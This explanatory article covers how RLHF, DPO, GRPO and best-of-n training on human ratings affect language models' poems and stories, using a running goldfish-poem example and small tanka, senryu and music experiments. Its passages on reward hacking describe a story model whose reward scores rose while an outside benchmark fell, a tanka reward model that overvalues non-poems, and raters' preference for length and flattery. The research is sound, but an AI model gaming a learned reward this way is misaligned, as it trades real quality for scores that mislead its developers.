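# Whether language models learn to improve at creative writing from human ratings of their output

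## What does it mean for a language model to learn writing from ratings?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write poems and stories. The companies that build them train them partly on people's judgements of what the models write. Someone reads two poems on the same subject and picks one, and many thousands of such choices go into the training. This training changes how the model writes, but it is harder to say whether the model writes better. The answer depends partly on what "learn" and "improve" mean.

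Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. It adds one token to the text and repeats the process until it has a sentence or a story. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first and largest stage of training teaches the model to predict the next token in text from the web, books, code and other documents. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several openly released models, puts the usual amount of training text at this stage at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. This stage produces a base model, which only continues text.

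A base model has processed many stories, but it does not reliably write one when asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example. The prompt was a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The base model, GPT-3, produced more writing assignments, such as writing a story about a young man's adventure in a distant age or one about a child with an imaginary friend. That is a reasonable guess at what would follow such a sentence on a page of school exercises. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after training on people's examples and ratings, wrote the story.

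### A goldfish poem and the rating loop

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and its accompanying lectures use the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" throughout. It is a convenient example to follow through the whole process.

Before rating begins, people supply examples of good answers. Lambert's lecture gives a haiku as an example answer to the goldfish request: "Bright little goldfish / Finds a sunrise in each wave / Small bowl, endless hope". Developers gather many such pairs of requests and answers and fine-tune the base model on them, meaning they continue its training on a small, chosen set of data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. After fine-tuning, the model usually answers a request for a poem with a poem.

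The model writes several goldfish poems, and a rater, meaning anyone whose ratings developers use for training or testing, compares them. This comparison can be hard. On 26 February 2025, in *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gave the goldfish request to two leading chatbots of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT with GPT-4o. One poem is in neat rhymed couplets and ends with the fish meeting each day "with love and grace". The other has looser lines and a small joke about a fish with three seconds of memory, for whom every lap of the bowl is new. Lambert asks which poem is better and which chatbot wrote each one, but answers neither question.

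The question of who is president of the United States has a right answer, so a developer can mark a model's reply without consulting anyone's taste. Some requests about poems can be checked this way too. In another chapter, *Preference Data*, Lambert asks for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, which a few lines of code can check. But no code can check whether the couplets are better than the joke, so developers use people's preferences in place of an answer key.

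The usual argument for learning from ratings is that judging writing is easier than producing it. Latent Space, a podcast that hosted Lambert, gave the example that you may struggle to write a poem but can easily say whether you like someone else's. That ease explains why the data are affordable, but it does not show that people can easily tell which of two poems is better, which may be a good deal harder.

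A rating can be a score for a single piece, say 4 out of 5, or a choice between two pieces. Developers mostly train on choices. Each choice yields a preference pair, which is two pieces written for the same prompt with a label on the one the rater preferred. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank several answers at once, which saves time because a ranking of four poems contains six pairs. Some rating forms also let people mark how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason, so if one rater chooses a poem about a goldfish for its joke and another chooses it because they dislike the couplets in the alternative, their choices produce identical data.

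Researchers use the pairs to train a second model, called the reward model. It takes a prompt and a piece of writing and returns a number that predicts how much people will like the piece. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

Developers then give the writing model new prompts, 31,000 in OpenAI's case, with no human judgements attached. When the model writes a goldfish poem, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the writing model's weights to make high-scoring poems more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody needs to read the poems written at this stage because the reward model's score replaces a reader's judgement, so any error in how it predicts people's taste affects the writing. Developers can afterwards collect new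 comparisons on the new model's output and repeat the process.

Developers still follow this basic method from 2022, although they have added stages and variants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from other AI models instead of people.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, says this training loop "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting. The loop used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the first training stage, so the model had little opportunity to learn anything new. Lambert holds a similar view of training after the base model, but considers it an open question whether today's much longer runs of reinforcement learning add new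 abilities. The base model could already produce charming and dreadful goldfish poems, as well as lists of poetry exercises. If OpenAI's account holds for creative writing, ratings change how likely the model is to produce each of these, rather than teaching it how to write the poem.

### What does not count as learning

People use "feedback" for at least two other things that leave the weights alone.

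Criticism in a conversation can change a chatbot's next draft without changing the model's weights. If a user says a goldfish poem is too sentimental, the complaint becomes part of the text the model continues, so the next draft can be less sentimental. Another user who asks for a goldfish poem a minute later will still get a sentimental one. Clicking the thumbs-up button under an answer doesn't change the weights immediately either. The company may later train on the click, as it would on any other rating, or may use it only to compare models.

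Better prompting can still achieve a lot, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how much. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to place in front of every request to GPT-3, and they used the reward model's scores to pick the winner. InstructGPT's win rate (the share of side-by-side comparisons in which raters prefer one model's piece) was 85% against plain GPT-3 and 71% against GPT-3 with the winning text. A good prompt therefore delivered part of the gain with no training, so a fair test of training has to compare the trained model with a well-prompted one.

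Best-of-n sampling can also be mistaken for learning. The model writes, for example, sixteen poems about a goldfish, a rater or a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Readers may well prefer it to a single draft. But selecting a poem doesn't change the model, so the average quality of its poems stays the same. The model learns only if developers then train it on the winning poems.

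### Two meanings of "improve"

The claim that a language model has improved after training on ratings can mean that raters now approve of its writing more often, or that the writing is better by some standard that does not depend on those raters. Philosophers dispute whether any such standard exists. The gap between approval and quality matters a great deal for a poem, but it seldom matters much for a question with a right answer, because careful raters will mostly approve of that answer.

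InstructGPT's 85% measures raters' approval. It has some bearing on creative writing, because almost half of the customer requests behind the comparison data were for what OpenAI labelled "generation", and the paper's sample request of that kind asks for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and the researchers who instructed them.

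Although InstructGPT's frog crosses the Roman forum on its way to ancient Greece, any rater would rightly choose its story over GPT-3's list of assignments, which isn't a story at all. That choice rewards doing what the user asked and gives little information about whether the prose is good. Some unknown part of the 85% must come from choices like this. Models now follow requests much more reliably than GPT-3 did, so a comparison between two current models is better evidence about the writing itself.

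A preference is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only beat the alternatives, so if both goldfish poems are trite, one of them still wins. Raters also tend to favour longer answers and certain kinds of formatting, and they give too much weight to how a piece begins and like flattery. If they pick the longer poem somewhat more often than its quality warrants, a model that learns to write longer poems will win more approval, though the poems may be no better, or may be padded. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes the reward model as combining tone, length, taste, the rater's culture and even the layout of the rating form into one number, and that number doesn't show which of these produced it.

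### Four checks

Four kinds of evidence help separate approval from quality, though no single test does so. All four rely on people or tests that supplied no training signal.

If only the people who rated the training data like the results, the model has fitted their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of raters who had no part in the training, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. They also divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters left out of their training 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters included in it and 50% for guessing. This is decent evidence that the training captured more than personal quirks, but weaker evidence about readers in general. The second group came from the same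 two staffing suppliers as the first, so the tests would not have detected tastes shared by that workforce.

OpenAI selected its raters for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to identify harmful text. Those qualifications suit judging a customer assistant better than judging poetry. Most raters in this field are lay raters, with no special training in writing. If poets and editors also prefer the trained model's work, the gain is harder to explain as a closer fit to lay taste. If they prefer the untrained model's work, somebody has to decide whether to go by their judgement or the lay raters'.

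A model might do well only on requests like those it trained on. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against the simplest version of this problem by testing InstructGPT on requests from customers who had contributed no training data. A new form is a harder test. Training on ratings of short rhymed verse may not improve a model's ghost stories, and training on ratings of single paragraphs may not improve its plots. InstructGPT's responses in other languages show how uneven such transfer can be. Its training data were more than 96% English, yet it answered a French request for a story about a frog in French. When given the same request in Swedish, it wrote the story in English and occasionally used the Swedish word "groda" for the frog.

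A rater usually sees only a handful of pieces at a time, so they can't notice that a model has used the same ending a hundred times before. Lambert's two goldfish poems come from rival companies' models, yet both are titled "The Optimistic Goldfish" and describe the fish as "bright and bold". Lambert prints three more goldfish poems elsewhere, including the haiku, and four of the five contain the word "endless". Two of the five are by GPT-4.5, one written with the rule about the letter g and one without, and both end by rhyming "roam" with "home". Any of these poems might win a comparison on its own. Five poems are weak evidence, though, and "endless" may come from the subject, since a fish in a bowl swims in circles. Separating the model's habits from what the subject suggests would take hundreds of pieces, along with many poems written by people given the same prompt.

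## How does a rating change what the model writes next?

Suppose a rater reads two goldfish poems and picks the one with the joke. That choice only changes the model's probabilities, so the next time someone asks for a goldfish poem, the model is slightly more likely to produce some texts and slightly less likely to produce others. It gets no explanation of the joke and no corrections to its couplets. The change takes two calculations. The first uses many raters' choices to produce a score for any poem, and the second uses those scores to adjust the model's probabilities.

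### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each poem has a hidden strength, here its reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers poem A to poem B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every poem's reward doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to another poem's reward.

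Nobody can observe the rewards, so researchers fit a reward model that estimates them from preference pairs. For each pair they compute

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and adjust the reward model's weights to make the average loss smaller. If the reward model scores the preferred poem one point above the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that poem one point below, the loss is 1.31. Each label records only a win, but the size of the gap comes back through numbers: if 73 of 100 raters choose the joke over the couplets, the average loss is smallest when the gap is about 1. Real data seldom contain the same pair a hundred times, so the reward model has to infer the gap from choices between similar poems. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers normally go through the pairs only once, because repeated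 passes lead to overfitting.

Putting every poem on a single scale hides disagreement among raters. If half of them love a strange poem and the other half dislike it, the formula gives it the same score as its rival, as it would if every rater had chosen at random.

### Reward against distance

The rewards now have to change the writing model. Training looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

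average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model, which is usually the fine-tuned model, not the base model. For each text the new model writes, the text's probability under the new model is divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over many texts. A larger β penalizes movement more heavily.

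Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for penalizing a model as it moves away from its original version. The reward model is accurate only on texts like those it was fitted to, and a model that moves too far stops producing such texts. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the best strategy would be to write the single highest-scoring poem every time.

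This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward / β) over every possible text, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The proof starts by dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign, which turns the task into minimising the average of log(new probability / starting probability) − reward / β. That average equals the KL distance between the new model and the distribution given by the formula, minus log Z. Z does not depend on the new model, so only the KL distance needs to be minimised. A KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best new model is the distribution given by the formula.

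### Four goldfish poems

In a simplified example, a language model can write only four poems about a goldfish: some stock couplets, a looser poem with a joke about memory, a haiku, and a monologue by a cat watching the bowl. The model nearly always writes one of the first two, but the reward model scores the monologue highest.

| Poem | Starting probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
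|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets | 0.60 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Joke | 0.30 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Haiku | 0.09 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Cat | 0.01 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

For β = 1, the solution multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(0), exp(1), exp(2) and exp(3), which are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. The products are 0.60, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 2.28, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.51 to 1.20. Always writing the cat poem would give a reward of 3, but the KL penalty would be log 100, or about 4.6, so the reward minus the penalty would be lower than for the untrained model. At β = 0.25 the penalty for the same change is only a quarter as large, and the solution puts most of the probability on the cat poem.

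Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the exponential of the reward gap between two poems is the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. At β = 1, training multiplies the ratio between the poems' probabilities by those odds. At β = 0.25, it multiplies the ratio by the odds raised to the fourth power, so a weak penalty can turn a moderate preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model's writing. For example, raters prefer the cat to the haiku only 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1, but training at β = 0.25 multiplies the cat's probability relative to the haiku's by 55. The haiku starts nine times as likely as the cat and ends about one-sixth as likely, although 27% of raters would still choose it.

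### Learning from a group of drafts

With four poems, Z is the sum of four numbers. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^250 different texts of fifty tokens, which is too many to add up, so nobody can compute Z for real poems. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution in small steps, using only drafts that the model writes.

One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of drafts for the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. Subtracting the group's mean score from a draft's own score gives the draft's advantage. Training then changes the weights by

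a small step × advantage × gradient of log(probability of the draft)

The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that draft more likely. If the draft scored above the group mean, its advantage is positive and training moves the weights in that direction. If it scored below, training moves them the opposite way. Researchers call this a policy-gradient update, where the "policy" is the model in training.

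A typical group of sixteen goldfish poems might contain ten sets of couplets, five jokes and one haiku. The mean reward is 0.44, so each set of couplets has an advantage of −0.44, each joke +0.56 and the haiku +1.56. Training therefore makes jokes more common at first. Once haiku and cats are common enough to lift the mean above 1, a joke with the same score is below average, and training starts to make jokes rarer.

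Two devices keep the steps small. The KL penalty is part of the calculation itself, and a clipping rule removes any benefit from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, since the drafts were written. DeepSeek's version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This is awkward when the drafts are nearly alike, because tiny differences between sixteen similar sets of couplets produce updates as large as real differences would.

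Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, left that division out when they trained a model to write short stories. In each of 200 training steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, so the reward model scored about 100,000 stories in all. The reward model's scores kept rising, but the model's score on an outside writing benchmark eventually fell. The run drew 6,400 prompts from a pool of 12,414, so the model had few chances, if any, to try the same prompt again. What it learned had to carry over to other stories, which favours general habits of tone, theme and structure over the solution to any particular story.

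The advantage is one number for the whole draft, and GRPO applies it to every token. If a haiku scores well because of its last line, training makes its weak first line more likely too. Averaging over many drafts partly corrects this, because if a weak line appears equally often in good and bad drafts, training makes it less likely about as often as it makes it more likely. But a word that merely tends to accompany what raters like, such as "endless" in poems with a hopeful ending, will become more likely along with the ending. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a mathematical solution separately. A poem could similarly be scored line by line, but somebody would have to judge each line, and a line's merit often depends on the ones around it.

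### Learning from pairs directly

DPO does without both the reward model and the drafts. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the probabilities:

reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both poems in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z. Only the gap between rewards matters, so Z, the quantity nobody could compute, cancels out. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two poems:

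loss = −log σ(β × log[new(preferred) / start(preferred)] − β × log[new(rejected) / start(rejected)])

This loss is the reward-model loss with each poem's reward replaced by β times the change in its log-probability. The substitution works for the four poems. At β = 1, the cat poem becomes 8.8 times as likely, so its log-probability rises by 2.18. The couplets fall to 0.44 of their starting probability, so their log-probability drops by 0.82. The difference between the two changes is 3, which equals the original gap in reward.

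Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred poem relative to the rejected one. The update is large when the model's current probabilities imply the wrong order and small when they already imply the right one. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. In tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the standard reinforcement-learning method of the time.

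The equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning holds for the ideal solution, and only if the Bradley-Terry assumption is right and the pairs cover enough of what the model might write. Real training doesn't fully meet either condition. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two poems, so training can lower the probability of both. Lambert points out that this often happens, with the rejected poem's probability falling more, and the freed probability may go to texts that no rater compared. He also cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning performed slightly better, and attributes part of the difference to DPO's use of old pairs, which may come from other models. Still, he considers the starting model and the data far more important than which DPO variant is used.

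### Keeping the best of n drafts

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the distribution of poems that reach the reader, and the same KL distance can measure how far the new distribution is from the old one. Researchers commonly gave this distance as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four drafts and 1.84 for sixteen. It grows slowly, since doubling the number of drafts adds at most about 0.7.

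Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this figure is an upper limit on the distance, which is often smaller. The formula is close when every text is improbable, as is normally true of whole poems, and n is not too large. It overestimates the distance when drafts repeat. Keeping the best of sixteen drafts from the four-poem model yields the joke 19% of the time, the haiku 67% and the cat 15%, and the true distance is 1.64. This model's distance can never exceed log 100, about 4.6, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

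Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner of n drafts beats a single ordinary draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for sixteen, as measured by the same reward used to pick the winner. Selection uses only the order of the rewards. If the cat's reward were 300 instead of 3, best-of-sixteen would give the same results, while the KL-penalised solution would produce almost nothing but cats.

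Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n often does as well as reinforcement learning or better at the same KL distance. But best-of-n requires many drafts for each poem. The untrained model would have to write about 189 drafts per request to produce the cat 85% of the time, as the trained model does at β = 0.25. Developers can instead generate drafts once and fine-tune the model on the winners. Lambert says this usually takes 10 to 30 drafts or more per prompt.

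### Poems the starting model almost never writes

Ratings are very effective at making a rare good poem common. The cat poem goes from 1 in 100 requests to 85 in 100, and the model needed no new skill to write it. But a poem that almost never appears can remain rare even if it has the highest reward. If we add a fifth poem to the example, with a reward of 4 and a starting probability of one in a trillion, it is the best of the five, but its new probability is only about five in a billion, even at β = 0.25. The solution multiplies starting probabilities, so a text that started at zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

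Sampling is a tighter limit in practice, because GRPO cannot directly reinforce a draft that the model never writes. A group of sixteen drafts has an 85% chance of containing no cat, and 100,000 drafts would almost certainly not include the fifth poem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) calls this limit a "base model barrier". Its guarantee that training needs a manageable number of scored drafts and steps covers only outputs to which the starting model already gives a reasonable probability.

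Researchers disagree about how firm this barrier is, and most of their evidence comes from problems with checkable answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes solving a problem more reliably from solving one that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports the view that training mostly improves reliability. A better method of sampling answers from a model without reinforcement learning nearly matched reinforcement learning on tasks like those used in training, and sometimes beat it on others. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner gave a model 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. It solved 20 before reinforcement learning and 19 after, and the ten it had failed remained unsolved. The sample was small, and the practitioner had not tested much longer training on more varied tasks. The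 distinction is also harder to apply to poems, because no answer key shows when a poem has been "solved". And since a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, the relevant measure is how many drafts it would need to produce a given poem, rather than whether it could.

A poem is made of many choices, and training can raise the probability of each one separately. Suppose an excellent goldfish poem depends on ten independent choices, such as the cat as narrator and a plain last line, and the starting model makes each of them one time in ten. All ten appear together once in ten billion drafts, but an average draft contains one, and some contain two or three. If the reward model scores those drafts a little higher, training makes each choice more common. When each has a probability of one half, the full poem appears about once in a thousand drafts, and at 0.9 each, about once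 in three. Training can therefore lead to the full poem without first rewarding a complete example. Training on other prompts can also help, because the same weights produce every text. Rewarding a funny monologue by a dog may make the cat narrator more likely, even if no goldfish draft has yet contained one.

This works only if raters also reward the partial steps. A twist ending may depend on a clue in the opening lines, and the clue alone may make a poem slightly worse. If raters mark down every version except the complete one, the small updates move the model away from writing it. DPO can avoid this problem because the model being trained doesn't have to write the preferred poem itself. Lambert describes two openly released models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one. However, DPO can lower the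 probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, so such a pair does not guarantee that the better poem becomes more likely.

Developers can also move the starting point from which they measure the KL penalty. Four rounds at β = 1, each starting from the result of the last, raise the cat's probability from 0.01 to 0.09, 0.34, 0.65 and finally 0.85. The final result is exactly the solution for β = 0.25, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward) once more. Although the solution is the same, the rounds can help in training because the drafts improve along the way. Only 15% of groups of sixteen contain a cat in the first round, but 77% do in the second. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when the starting point is fixed, a strong penalty limits improvement, while a weak one lets the model lose good answers that it used to produce.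 Resetting the starting point avoids both problems, provided that training solves each round accurately enough.

The rewards must also remain accurate as the writing changes. A reward model fitted to comparisons between couplets and jokes has little basis for scoring two cat monologues, so developers ask people to rate the new drafts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) did this during training, refitting the reward model 19 times on a growing set of labels. The new labels mattered for summarising but not for simpler style tasks. The first batch of ratings may therefore be enough for a model that only has to sound more cheerful, but a model that starts writing a kind of poem its raters have never compared probably needs more.

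*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes developers who send new versions of a model to raters about once a week, and cites evidence that people judge the resulting models significantly better. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that more frequent updates help further, but that training a new model each time becomes expensive. Its method therefore updates the reward model and the writing model continuously as raters make their choices. Anthropic used repeated rounds of rating and retraining for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). That paper also notes that training on ratings tends to narrow the range of what a model writes, so each new round may give raters less variety to choose from.

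## What happened when models were trained on ratings of poems?

Researchers have run few direct experiments on poems, and most are small. *Computational Approaches to Automatic Poetry Generation and Evaluation* (Koziev and Sinev, 2026), a survey of work from 2017 to 2025, lists scarce data and alignment with human preferences among the field's basic difficulties.

A poem could get higher ratings because it has the correct syllable count, because fewer of its lines repeat or make no sense, or because it is better poetry, and only the first two are easy to check.

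### One sentence of fiction

The earliest relevant experiment used prose. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on books, then had it continue short excerpts from fiction by about a sentence. Raters hired through Scale AI picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

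Models trained on 5,000 choices per task beat the untrained model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description, when three raters voted on each of 1,024 new excerpts. Training on 20,000 choices improved the results by at most a small margin, which could easily be noise. The happiness model also won 77% of comparisons with a model trained to score well on a program that recognises positive Amazon reviews, so it had learned something from the raters that a ready-made measure of cheerfulness didn't capture.

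The printed samples show what the models learned. In one excerpt, three people are trying to help some terrified villagers and walk up to the counter of a police station. The untrained model has them introduce themselves or ask for an officer. The constable smiles in all three of the trained model's continuations. In another excerpt, a character called Ailia has just asked whether it is safe to travel. One of the untrained model's continuations answers her. The model trained on descriptiveness writes about eyes wide in the moonlight, a drawn sword and a wrinkled nose, but doesn't answer her. Its sentences are more descriptive, as the raters wanted, but a novelist might well prefer the continuation that answers the question.

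Ziegler and colleagues never asked the raters which sentence was better written, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The people who tested the models came from the same Scale AI workforce that had supplied the training data, and the researchers called this kind of test "perilous". When the researchers picked the happiest of four continuations themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the hired raters only 38% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In a separate task, raters preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers suspected that raters were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

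### One rater and 7,429 pairs

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had already used GPT-2 to generate poems and music, tried OpenAI's published code on whole pieces between November 2019 and January 2020. *GPT-2 Preference Learning* explains that the approach was appealing because a model can be trained to imitate a critic without anyone having to define good poetry or collect better poems.

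The project started with both poems and music, but Branwen dropped poetry after a few rounds. All 7,429 rated pairs were tunes in ABC notation, which writes melodies as plain text. Branwen was the only rater and went through 23 rounds of rating, retraining and generating new samples. The training seemed to reduce GPT-2's tendency to get stuck repeating the same passage, though it could also go wrong and cause repetition.

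Branwen then compared tunes from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which, in a test that again covered only music. The trained model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (Branwen mistakenly gives 46%). If the two models were equally good, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about one time in ten, so the test doesn't show that training made the tunes worse, but it does make a large improvement very unlikely. The conditions were about as favourable to the method as they could be, since the model had been trained on the judge's own preferences.

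Branwen's main suggestion is that there were too few ratings. A choice between two tunes carries at most one bit of information, so all 7,429 choices hold less than a kilobyte, roughly the size of a 150-word paragraph. Branwen also blames reinforcement learning itself, because a score doesn't show the model what a better piece would have looked like. Branwen proposed dropping the separate writing model and using the reward model directly to work out how a given piece should change. Branwen had already tried letting the model drift far from its starting behaviour, hoping it would produce strange tunes whose ratings would improve the reward model, but it only produced slight variations on the same tunes.

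The number of ratings can't be the whole explanation, because Ziegler's team succeeded with 5,000 choices. Each was among four options and carried at most two bits, so together they held at most a little over a kilobyte of information. The difference in task probably matters more. Ziegler's team asked for "vividly descriptive" text, a single property that a model can show in one sentence and that GPT-2 could already produce. Branwen rated whole tunes for overall quality, which depends on how the parts fit together, and a small model may seldom have written a good example for training to reinforce. Whole poems would present the same difficulty, but Branwen's project produced no result for poetry.

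### Haiku, tanka and senryu

Short Japanese forms avoid some of these problems because a rater can take in the whole piece at a glance. *Leveraging Human Preferences to Master Poetry* (Pardinas, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a reward model can learn to judge haiku from human feedback and then improve a model's haiku through reinforcement learning. The motivation was that models fine-tuned on examples could produce haiku that were toxic, off-topic or incoherent, or that broke the usual 5-7-5 pattern. A model could avoid all of these faults and still write a dull haiku. The paper's abstract gives no result, so the evidence on short forms has to come from two Japanese projects of 2024.

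The first study concerns tanka, which have five lines of 5, 7, 5, 7 and 7 morae (short beats, roughly syllables). Haneda, Urakawa and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFを用いた「面白い」短歌の自動生成の試み* ("An attempt to generate 'interesting' tanka automatically using RLHF"), used likes from Utakata, a website where people post tanka and like one another's work, instead of hiring raters. They paired 2,490 poems that had at least ten likes with 2,490 that had exactly one. They left out poems with no likes, which might have gone unread. Their reward model picked the more popular poem in 77% of test pairs.

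Before using any of this, they fine-tuned a Japanese model with 3.6 billion parameters on 11,299 of the better-liked tanka. That cut the average length of its poems from 92 morae to 30.5, close to the required 31, but didn't raise their reward scores. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from −0.495 to 0.724 and hardly changed the length.

Human tanka with ten or more likes average only 0.247 on the same scale. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap implies that readers would choose a typical machine tanka over a typical popular human one about 62% of the time. Haneda and colleagues took the high scores as a sign that people would tend to like the poems, but they didn't test this with readers, and they acknowledge that the match between the scores and human judgement still needs checking. One reason for doubt is that their reward model gave "Tonight's menu is grilled meat",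 which isn't a tanka at all, a score of −0.02, well above the average of −0.64 for real tanka with one like. The machine tanka may have scored higher than popular human ones because they were better, or because the model had learned to produce something the reward model overvalues.

The researchers' reading of the poems is more encouraging. Before reinforcement learning, many poems were the right length but made no sense. Afterwards, most made sense, and more of them described a scene or used devices such as ending on a noun. One of the highest-scoring examples describes cats at the top of a cat tower, swaying in the wind in a wintry garden. If this reading is right, the model learned from the likes to avoid nonsense and to imitate some of the style of popular tanka. It didn't learn the rhythm, since most of its poems still failed to divide into 5-7-5-7-7, even when the total length was about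 right. This is to be expected, because people trying to write tanka wrote both the liked and the less-liked poems, and when both poems in a pair keep the form, the label carries no information about it.

The other project had human testers. In *おもしろい川柳の生成* ("Generating funny senryu"), Ota, Kawahara and Nomura (2024) trained a Japanese version of GPT-2 to write senryu, which share the 5-7-5 pattern of haiku but are comic or satirical. The model first learned to follow mora counts and topics from about 2.3 million Wikipedia passages, then trained on about 580,000 senryu from a website. Only the third and last step used ratings. The team assembled five poems for each of 400 topics. The model wrote nearly all of them, but each set included a contest winner where one existed. Ten crowd workers judged each of the ten possible pairs in a set, for a total of 40,000 judgements.

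The ratings made the poems somewhat funnier but had no visible effect on the mora count or on how many poems passed as senryu. Most judges accepted 4 poems out of 100 as senryu after the Wikipedia step, 70 after training on real senryu, and 71 after reinforcement learning on the ratings. Ten people rated how funny each poem was on a four-point scale, and the average rose from 2.20 to 2.39 with reinforcement learning. An ordinary GPT-2 fine-tuned on senryu without the Wikipedia step scored 1.70, so better preparation and more careful fine-tuning together made more difference than the ratings did.

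The team's favourite comparison uses the topic "sports". Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote something like "Injured as I am, ice skating will do for me." Afterwards it wrote that a mother-in-law's verbal attacks never have any brakes, with a pun on the word for "attack". The second poem is clearly funnier, but it has little to do with sports, and by the usual count its pattern is 5-8-6 instead of the standard 5-7-5.

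A gain of 0.19 points on 100 poems is modest, and Ota and colleagues give no margin of error. The testers were also crowd workers, and it is unclear from the paper whether any of them had rated the training pairs. Still, this is the best evidence from the poem experiments that models can learn more from ratings than form and how to avoid mistakes, because the two models differed only in the final step and people judged the results. Senryu may also be an unusually favourable case. A comic poem is supposed to make people laugh, so it is arguably better if more readers find it funny, but few people would accept the same argument for an elegy.

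### Chinese poems in borrowed styles

In *Romanian Style Chinese Modern Poetry Generation* (2025), a team in Shenyang and Beijing wanted a model to write modern Chinese poems that read like translations of Romanian poetry. Ten native Chinese speakers who knew Romanian literature chose their favourites among poems, with instructions to consider relevance, coherence, originality and use of language. The team trained the model on these choices with DPO. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs. It names the model as GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had not released, and doesn't explain how the team applied DPO to it.

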